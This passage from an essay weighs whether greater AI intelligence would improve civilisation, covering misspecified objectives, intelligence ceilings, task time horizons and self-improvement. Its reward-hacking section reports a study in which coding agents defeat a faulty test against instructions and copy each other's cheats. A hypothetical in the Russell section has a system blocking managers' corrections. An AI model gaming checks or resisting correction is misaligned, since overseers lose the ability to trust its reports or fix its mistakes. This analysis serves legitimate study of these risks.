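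Whether this defence of cognitive enhancement succeeds depends on what "cognitive" covers. If it includes wisdom, Carter and Gordon are right that the danger is smaller. But a pill that improved only memory would make a poisoner more capable without making him wiser, and Persson and Savulescu's worry would fully apply. Intelligence in the AI researchers' sense is closer to what the pill provides. Carter and Gordon's practical advice avoids the problem of definition. They suggested dropping the labels and asking which trait each proposed enhancement would improve, whether it would lead people to treat each other better, and whether it would make destructive technology more likely.

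Harris also objected to the proposal that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, because he thought there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing. Persson and Savulescu answered that decent people already find some acts unthinkable and are no less free for it. The objection matters less for machines, since few people would want a machine that was free to harm them.

### Machines with fixed objectives

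A machine could do great harm even if everyone who built and used it meant well. Russell described what he called the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works for chess, where the rules define winning exactly. Outside such games, people can hardly ever say completely and correctly what they want. Russell compared the problem to stories about genies, in which people always use their third wish to undo the first two.

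When a machine's objective is badly specified, the damage grows with the machine's ability. Suppose a hospital tells a machine to shorten its waiting list. A fairly simple system might fill cancelled appointments, as the hospital intended. A more capable one might make the booking form so confusing that many patients give up, because that shortens the list faster. A still more capable system might stop managers from correcting the form, since that would make the list longer. Each system is better than the last at achieving the stated objective, but patients are worse off with the second than the first, and worse still with the third. AI research, in Russell's words, has aimed at systems that are "better at making decisions", which does not ensure that the decisions themselves are better.

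The problem Russell describes arises when people give a machine an objective that leaves out something important. It can arise even if the machine has no strange desires, or no feelings at all. Factory farming is similar, because the industry has become extremely good at lowering the price of meat, and that price does not include the harm to the animals.

His remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and look for evidence of it in what people do. One result concerns the off switch. Suppose a robot thinks that its plan is equally likely to be worth 20 or −10 to its owner. If it goes ahead at once, the expected value is 5, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the owner decide, the owner will allow the plan when it is worth 20 and stop it when it is worth −10, so the expected value is 10. In general, where *U* is the plan's value to the owner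 and E stands for the expected value,

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of letting the owner decide, and the right side is the value of the robot's best choice on its own. A robot certain of *U* would gain nothing by leaving the switch within reach, so the advantage comes from its uncertainty about *U*.

The calculation assumes that the owner judges the plan correctly. Russell accepts that people often act against their own preferences, as when a chess player loses through a bad move. A machine that assumed the move was deliberate might conclude that the player wanted to lose. Russell also admits that his remedy would not stop a malicious person from deploying a badly designed system. Good's condition that the machine be docile would not prevent misuse either, because a docile machine would obey a malicious owner too.

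### Cheating among AI agents

AI systems already sometimes meet a stated objective in ways that defeat its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether this behaviour spreads between AI agents. The study comprised 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial models. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the wrong answer just for that test.

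In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In the next, agents worked in teams and could read what their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid traced some of the cheating to a sentence telling agents that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated without seeing anyone else do it.

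Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped, but much less when the record marked the cheat as accepted. In that case 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% with no label.

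If machines became powerful by building on each other's work, as people have done, the same sharing could spread their faults. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently from the other models. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggested that differences in training might explain this. Ability does not seem to explain the difference, since the older GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra both cheated far more often after seeing an accepted cheat. One would expect this if intelligence and good conduct can vary separately.

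The experiments do not show how common such cheating is in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Still, every agent had clear instructions not to cheat, and the models that disobeyed had no difficulty writing working code.

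### From more powerful to better

More intelligence makes a civilisation better only if the people who direct that intelligence want things worth having, and not only for themselves. A machine that did exactly what a poultry company wanted could make chicken cheaper by packing the birds more tightly. The machines must also act on what people want, including what they forgot to mention. Even if most people and machines mean well, a few can destroy what many have built, so a civilisation also needs ways to stop those few and to correct mistakes before they become permanent.

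Intelligence can help people recognise that an animal is in pain, see that a belief about foreigners is false, or detect an epidemic early. But someone also has to care about the animal, and a government has to pay for the laboratory that monitors for epidemics.

These conditions have never fully held, yet science has probably done far more good than harm. Most people who used it wanted ordinary things such as food and health, and there was usually time to correct mistakes. People may still want the same things when they have much more capable machines, but they may have less time to correct their mistakes.

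## What much greater intelligence would be and whether it has a ceiling

The second premise is that machines can greatly expand the intelligence available. It is hard to test because intelligence has no agreed unit. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that no measure of AI works like the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. A test can show that one system is better than another without showing how much better.

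The rate of progress in chess depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a fairly steady rate in Elo points, the ratings that players use. But as Ord (2026) explained in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Elo points are logarithms of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every ten years also multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten in that time. Its progress is steady in Elo points and exponential in strength, and both scales are valid.

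Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general measure, which scores an agent on every task that a computer could simulate:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is a task, *V* is the reward the agent can expect from it, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Simple tasks therefore count for more. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), uses the score as a loose guide to what "more intelligent" could mean. Legg and Hutter both contributed to the report. Nobody can calculate the score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Two agents could also have the same score but very different abilities.

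### Faster, more numerous or better

Machines could add to the world's intelligence by thinking faster, being more numerous, working together better, or thinking better. Bostrom drew much the same distinction in *Superintelligence*, though he put numbers and organisation in one category.

The simplest form of greater intelligence is speed. A program that reasoned exactly as a good engineer does, but a hundred times as fast, would do a year's thinking in less than four days. The engineer could eventually have had all the same ideas, and the program would still have to wait for physical processes such as concrete setting.

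Genewein and colleagues estimated how quickly the number of copies of an AI system could grow. Over the past decade, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on computers about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of AI programs about threefold. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 11-fold a year, which they rounded down to tenfold. If that continued for another decade, companies could run ten billion copies of a system, more than the number of people alive, for every one they run today. Even if spending stopped growing, they expected the cost of a given job to fall fourfold each year, so a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. Nobody knows whether these trends will last, and future systems may each need more computing power, which would leave fewer copies.

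A large workforce achieves little if its members cannot coordinate. Human organisations have layers of managers partly because one person can listen to only a few others. Genewein and colleagues suggested that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee and would need fewer layers. AI systems of the same design can also directly pass on what they have learned, whereas people have to put it into words. But near-identical systems may lack the variety that helps human teams.

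Numbers and organisation may not make up for a lack of insight. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that under the standard economic model of research, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli found this implausible, and if it is, some discoveries need better thinkers.

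Hardly anyone doubts that companies can build more and faster computers, so the argument about a ceiling is mostly about the quality of thought.

### Why brains are unlikely to be the best possible

Hawking and colleagues argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and light travels three million times as fast.

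The brain is also far from the physical limit on energy. Landauer's principle, which Genewein and colleagues list among the limits on any intelligence, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by factors of thousands, but 10¹⁵ operations a second is a typical figure. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the minimum power would be about 0.003 watts. The brain uses about 20 watts, several thousand times as much.

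So evolution did not find the best arrangement of matter for speed or energy efficiency, as we might expect given that brains had to be made of living cells. Engineers may not be able to do better on both, since the computers that run today's largest models use far more power than a brain does. A faster or more efficient brain would not necessarily have deeper thoughts.

The differences between people are a better reason to think that the quality of intelligence could improve. Great mathematicians have brains of about the same size and power use as ordinary ones. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the best brain so far were also the best possible.

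Genewein and colleagues describe Neil Lawrence's suggestion that people may benefit from taking in and giving out information much more slowly than they can process it, because this limitation forces them to form compact ideas about the world and each other. A machine that can read several books in seconds has less need of such ideas and might never learn to form them. Models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human concepts, but Genewein and colleagues left open whether that is enough.

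### Four routes to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* defines an AGI as a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. By its rough standard, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, so that they cannot win by building a superintelligence to solve the problem.

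Genewein and colleagues described four routes from one to the other, which developers could follow at the same time:

- **Scale.** Developers train larger models on more data with more computing power. Past gains have followed fairly regular curves, but high-quality text may run out later this decade, and nobody knows whether greater size will keep bringing new abilities.
- **New designs.** Researchers find a different way to build AI, perhaps one that learns from much less data. Such breakthroughs are almost impossible to predict.
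- **Groups.** Many AGIs work together and achieve more than any of them could alone, as the members of a research institute do.
- **Self-improvement.** AI speeds up AI research, so that each generation of systems helps to build a better one.

A group of AI systems could be superintelligent even if no member were cleverer than a person. Genewein and colleagues imagined millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than before, and thought it hard to deny that together they would be superintelligent. They concluded that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of machines count.

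### Chollet's ball

In theory, intelligence has a ceiling. Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every hypothesis a computer could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. It revises the weights as evidence comes in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence. But no computer can run AIXI exactly, so every real mind falls short of it, and the disagreement is about how far short humans fall.

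François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks human intelligence is fairly close to the limit. In posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes, he called intelligence a "conversion ratio", meaning how efficiently a mind turns inputs such as experience into skill, and argued that this efficiency has a maximum. He compared raising it to "making the ball rounder", because once a ball is almost spherical, more polishing changes little. He accepted that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but thought people could get most of these by using computers as tools.

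A maximum matters only if people are near it. If people reach 80% of the best possible ratio, a perfect mind would learn only a quarter more than they do from the same experience, but it would learn a hundred times as much if they reach 1%. The posts that Smith quotes give no figure for how close people are to the maximum.

Recent results in mathematics are some evidence against Chollet's view. Smith's examples include an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. If human mathematicians had been close to the limit, one might have expected machines to fail at such problems too. But Chollet could reply that the machine succeeded through speed and memory rather than by learning more from the same evidence.

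Smith himself had suggested that people may be near the limit at some tasks and far from it at others. He wrote that talking to Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when talking about where to have lunch. AI might surpass Tao at mathematics and still never choose restaurants much better than a thoughtful person does.

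### Forecasting and chance

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there are relatively few real-world tasks in which AI could far outperform people, as it has in chess. In many others, they thought, chance causes most of the remaining errors, and no amount of intelligence can remove them. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

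The usual way of scoring forecasts makes their point clear. A Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A forecaster who says 60% will score 0.22 on average, while a perfect one who says 70% will score 0.21. Perfect judgement improves the score by only 0.01 here, because almost all of the score comes from chance.

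But how much is down to chance depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose better polling would show that half of such candidates really have a 90% chance of winning and the other half 50%. A forecaster with the polls would score 0.17, a much bigger improvement than perfect judgement would bring without the polls. A machine that found and read more evidence could therefore forecast better than people even if it reasoned no better.

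Some systems also limit the value of evidence. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a useful forecast by only about twenty days.

The available results for AI forecasting fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but are too old to settle it. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that elite human forecasters still beat the best language model on its ForecastBench test, scoring 0.081 to the model's 0.101 after adjusting for question difficulty (lower is better). Models had been improving steadily, and the institute's trend line put them level with the elite forecasters in about November 2026. That would still be consistent with the prediction, which would fail only if models went on to beat good human teams by a clear margin.

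### Ideas that people might never grasp

The physicist David Deutsch argued for a different kind of ceiling in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that human minds can already explain anything that has an explanation. His argument draws on computing, where any general-purpose computer can run any program given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks minds are universal in a similar way, so a mind that can create explanations at all can in principle reach any of them, and people can use tools to add any speed or memory they need. On this view, a machine could think faster than people but could not understand anything that was permanently beyond them.

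Deutsch could be right about what people can understand in principle and the second premise could still be true, because in practice a large enough difference in speed decides what anyone finds out. A clerk with a pencil can in principle do any calculation that a data centre does. But if the data centre performs 10²⁰ operations a second and the clerk performs one, the clerk would need about three trillion years to match one second of its work.

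Smith thinks machines could also use "cloud laws", his term for patterns that are too complex for a person to grasp or explain but not so complex as to be chaotic. His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human conversation and made little progress. Language models then learned to converse without anyone having found such principles. Smith suggests that economies, plasmas or turbulent air might follow cloud laws too. If so, AI's advantage would come from holding huge amounts of data in memory at once, as it might hold the tricks of Zeiss's workers.

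This is a good reply to Chollet's claim that people can get the same benefits from tools, because scientists with computers still have to explain their findings to each other. But language may be a misleading example. Every language has to be simple enough for children to learn, so human brains could always learn its patterns, even if nobody could write them down. Turbulent air may not have any learnable patterns.

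Even if Chollet is right about quality and there are no cloud laws, people could still make more machine intelligence whenever they like, as Smith points out.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures AI progress by how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. It then fits a curve to show how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

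In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In a November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

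Even specialists have found the pace hard to judge. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The November figure was close to her January guess, although METR had made the tasks harder by then.

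METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon of 27 hours measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long a model can work alone. AI usually finishes the tasks several times faster than people do. The figure also does not mean that a model can do half of all the work that takes people 27 hours, because the tasks tested are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less time. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several powers of ten.

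The figures for long tasks are also imprecise. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

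Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. It is therefore much easier for AI to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

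In November METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because people did better, these failures are not evidence of a ceiling on intelligence. They may be a result of training, which works best when a computer can check the answer, and nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

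### Machines that build better machines

Ord worked out what kinds of growth Good's intelligence explosion could produce. Let *A* be the capability of AI and d*A*/d*t* the rate at which it increases. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to capability:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*

If capability, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to its current level, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If the rate instead depends on a higher power of capability, such as *A*², each doubling takes less time than the one before. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and the equation gives infinite capability at a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

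Economists' models of self-improvement usually consider only powers of *A*, which suggests that any growth faster than exponential must end in a singularity. Ord showed that there are cases in between. For a general rule d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), the time needed to reach infinite capability from a starting level *A*₀ is

*t** = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs only if this total is finite. For *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A* it is infinite, so capability stays finite on every date, though it eventually outgrows every exponential.

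The three kinds of growth can look very similar at first. In this example, capability starts at 2 and initially grows by 1 unit a year under each rule:

| Years | d*A*/d*t* = *A*/2 | d*A*/d*t* = (*A* log₂ *A*)/2 | d*A*/d*t* = *A*²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 19 | infinite |
| 4 | 15 | about 250,000 | – |

After a year and a half, the two faster rules give almost the same result, but after two years one gives 19 and the other infinity. Ord warned that nobody can tell from a limited period of growth whether a singularity lies ahead. He doesn't expect anything real to become infinite, and takes a singularity as a sign that the equation must stop being accurate before that date.

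The equations also treat improvement as continuous, whereas in practice somebody has to design, train and test each new system. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". He illustrates its importance with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI does all the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite.

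Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. Speed would have increased 64-fold by the end of the fourth year and about 260,000-fold by the end of the fifth. This growth is still extraordinary, but it is exponential once rounds reach the one-month minimum, and speed never becomes infinite. Ord proved that any minimum time, however short, rules out a singularity, no matter how much each round achieves. But if the times shrink towards zero fast enough, even small gains in each round can produce one, as long as the gains add up without limit.

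Ord thinks it very likely that each round of improvement has a minimum duration. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving how models learn from their training data takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same. Ord therefore considers it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over the research, settle into a fast exponential, and finally level off. Growth might level off well below the limits of intelligence, because even the best possible neural network could be much worse than some other design that nobody had found.

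Two economic studies from 2026 estimated whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without more researchers or computers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues measured capability on an index from the research group Epoch AI. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9%, but thought it had been rising.

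Tadepalli distinguished two kinds of progress that must happen together. AI must become able to do more of the tasks in AI research, or the tasks left to people will limit the pace of research. It must also do each task with less computing power, or a fixed number of computers will not have enough capacity. Tadepalli estimated how many times each kind of progress doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both figures must exceed one for progress to accelerate. The estimate was 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations, so on this evidence an explosion is about as likely as not.

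AI has already made some research faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR saw no obstacle that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

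A doubling of speed could be the start of an intelligence explosion or a single gain from better tools. Ord suggested requiring the leading AI companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, since an explosion depends heavily on that time.

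## Which limits on human achievement intelligence can remove

Even a very fast intelligence explosion would remove only the limits that come from a shortage of intelligence. Hawking and colleagues wrote in The Independent in 2014 that "there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", but their reason, that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain, applies only to computing. A better computer does not make cells grow faster in a dish or make two countries settle a dispute over an island. To test the third premise, we need to look at each kind of limit separately.

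In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He said they would still be limited by the speed of the outside world, missing data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints from humans, and physical laws. Genewein and colleagues drew up a similar list for superintelligence and added the limits of computation and logic. The table below also includes the two shortages that intelligence relieves most directly, and goods that are scarce by nature, which neither list mentions.

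| Limit | Example | Effect of more intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing know-how | Nobody knows how to prevent Alzheimer's disease | Removes it, if people have the evidence or can collect it |
| Scarce mental labour | A district has one doctor for 20,000 people | Removes much of it |
| Missing data | Physicists cannot tell which of their theories is true | Works around it with better instruments |
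| Time experiments take | A drug may have side effects after five years | Works around some of it |
| Problems too hard to compute | A van has to visit hundreds of addresses by the shortest route | Works around it with good approximations |
| Chaotic systems | The weather in three months' time | Leaves it |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | Leaves it |
| Conflicting interests and consent | Two countries claim the same island | Sometimes finds a deal, otherwise leaves it |
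| Goods scarce by nature | First place in a race, or land by the sea | Leaves rank, works around some shortages of land |

### Missing ideas and too few experts

Sometimes the evidence for a discovery is available but nobody has put it together. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He thinks sufficiently clever researchers could make hundreds more such discoveries. He estimates that major discoveries, made about once a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, sometimes on small budgets, so he infers that skill is the main limit. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

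This evidence is weaker than it looks. A researcher who has made one great discovery attracts better students and equipment, which help with the next. Hindsight can also make it seem that only an idea was missing. Biologists worked out what CRISPR does partly by matching it against databases of viral genes that other scientists had spent years filling. Still, somebody could probably have thought of gene editing sooner, and a machine that had read every paper in biology would be well placed to notice such connections.

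In other cases people know what to do, but too few of them can do it. Amodei notes that doctors can already fit a cancer treatment to a tumour's genes, but that this is hugely expensive because it takes so much expert time. A machine would only have to match the experts at a lower cost, without discovering anything new, so this is probably the safest part of the third premise.

### Waiting for the world

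Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow and animals to age, and they often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A thousand laboratories can test a thousand drugs in the same year, but they cannot divide a five-year study among themselves and finish it in two days.

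Amodei argues that limits on achievement constrain intelligence tightly at first, but that intelligence then increasingly "routes around" them. For example, scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or simulate some experiments on a computer. He therefore expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical that it could fit a century's progress into one year.

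His general point is convincing, though he admits the figures are guesses. Workarounds also take time to establish. Researchers can rely on a simulated liver only after checking that it responds to drugs as real livers do. The early years of powerful AI might therefore bring less visible progress in medicine than the later ones.

### Computation, chaos and physical law

A van driver can make 20 deliveries in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, and each extra delivery multiplies that number. Software still finds very good routes in seconds by ignoring most of the bad ones. Genewein and colleagues point out that the limits computer scientists study often concern the worst possible case, and that most practical problems are easier.

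Some of these limits may not exist. The exponential time hypothesis is the conjecture that, for a certain kind of logic puzzle, the time any program needs must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it among what AI systems produced in 2026. Intelligence can therefore remove a supposed limit by showing that it doesn't exist, but it cannot do this to a proven limit, such as Turing's theorem that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

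Even a superintelligence could not forecast chaotic systems such as the weather far in advance, but people can often manage without such forecasts. Engineers, for example, can build a flood barrier without knowing when the next storm will come.

Physical laws are the firmest limits. A message to Mars takes at least three minutes to arrive, and "pudding does not unstir", as Amodei put it. But most human activity is far from these limits. Genewein and colleagues admitted that their list of limits is not enough to tell whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

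### What other people want

Amodei includes laws, habits and the behaviour of governments among the constraints from humans. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. Better information might remove constraints that rest on mistakes, but some constraints are there to protect people. A patient's right to refuse treatment can slow medicine down, but it would be wrong for an AI to frighten patients into agreeing.

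Conflicts of interest also vary in whether intelligence can resolve them. It can help when people have misunderstood each other, or when they are fighting over something it can make more plentiful. If two farmers quarrel over a stream, for example, better irrigation might give both of them enough water. Intelligence can't help when each side mainly wants to be above the other, as when two brothers each want to be king, because no invention will satisfy them both.

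Economists use the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on having more or better than other people. If every student had an AI tutor, they might all learn more, but only a tenth of them could be in the top tenth of the class. Land is slightly different because people can find substitutes for it. Engineers can reclaim land from the sea, and faster trains let more people live within easy reach of the coast, but those people can't all have the same quiet beach.

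### Deutsch on what knowledge can achieve

Deutsch recognises far fewer limits. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argued that every physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". In a conversation with Deutsch transcribed in *All Problems Are Solvable*, the writer Sam Harris restated the reasoning. If people with complete knowledge still could not do something, some regularity in nature would have to be preventing them, and the laws of nature could explain that regularity. One of Deutsch's examples is a simple nuclear fusion reactor, which nobody can yet build, though physicists are confident that no law rules it out.

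From this he derives what he calls the principle of optimism, that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge". He writes that when people try to improve something and fail, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time".

The argument is hard to fault, but it proves less than it seems to. Deutsch applies it to changes that people make "in a given time with given resources". Curing a patient by Friday with only what a village clinic has might therefore be physically impossible, even if a good laboratory could find a cure in ten years. On this reading, he and Amodei could agree about nearly every limit of time and materials, and differ mainly in what they call those limits.

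Knowledge is also different from intelligence. Nobody knows what a new drug does to people after five years until some of them have taken it for that long, or until biologists understand the body well enough to calculate the answer. Without that evidence, even a brilliant mind would lack the knowledge. The third premise holds only if intelligence is what is missing, and Deutsch's principle does not show that it is.

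Deutsch's principle also applies to only one change at a time. The right knowledge might enable either Ann or Bob to win an election, but not both. Deutsch could reply that moral knowledge is knowledge too, and that people with enough of it would stop wanting things that harm each other. This reply would work only if knowing what is right led people to want it, which Hume denied.

### A proof and a drug

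Mathematics comes closer than any other science to needing nothing but thought. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, numbers with a real and an imaginary part. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. This is the Riemann hypothesis, and it implies that a standard formula for counting prime numbers is very accurate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis guarantees that the formula is out by no more than about 1.1 million.

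*Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) reported in May that hardly anyone was working on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Anthropic's model Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that only a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

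The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Volunteers took about a day to check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proved exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

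Other long-open problems were solved in the same few months. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, describes the 722 manuscripts on open problems that OpenAI announced on 6 October, and could think of nothing comparable in the history of mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. In September OpenAI released a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It showed that, according to the equations, a fluid under an outside force can break down in a finite time. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof. Neither result makes the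 weather easier to forecast, because forecasters would still lack exact measurements of the air.

People still contributed a great deal to the Riemann proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The proof also draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But nobody had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, and combining the existing work into a proof took a large increase in the supply of mathematical thinking.

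AI can speed up the search for new drugs, but testing them in patients still takes time. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but still had to test it in patients. Before approving a drug, regulators usually require a Phase 3 trial, which compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group of patients. Lung scarring usually gets worse over months or years, so however quickly AI found the drug, patients would have to take it for long enough to show whether it worked.

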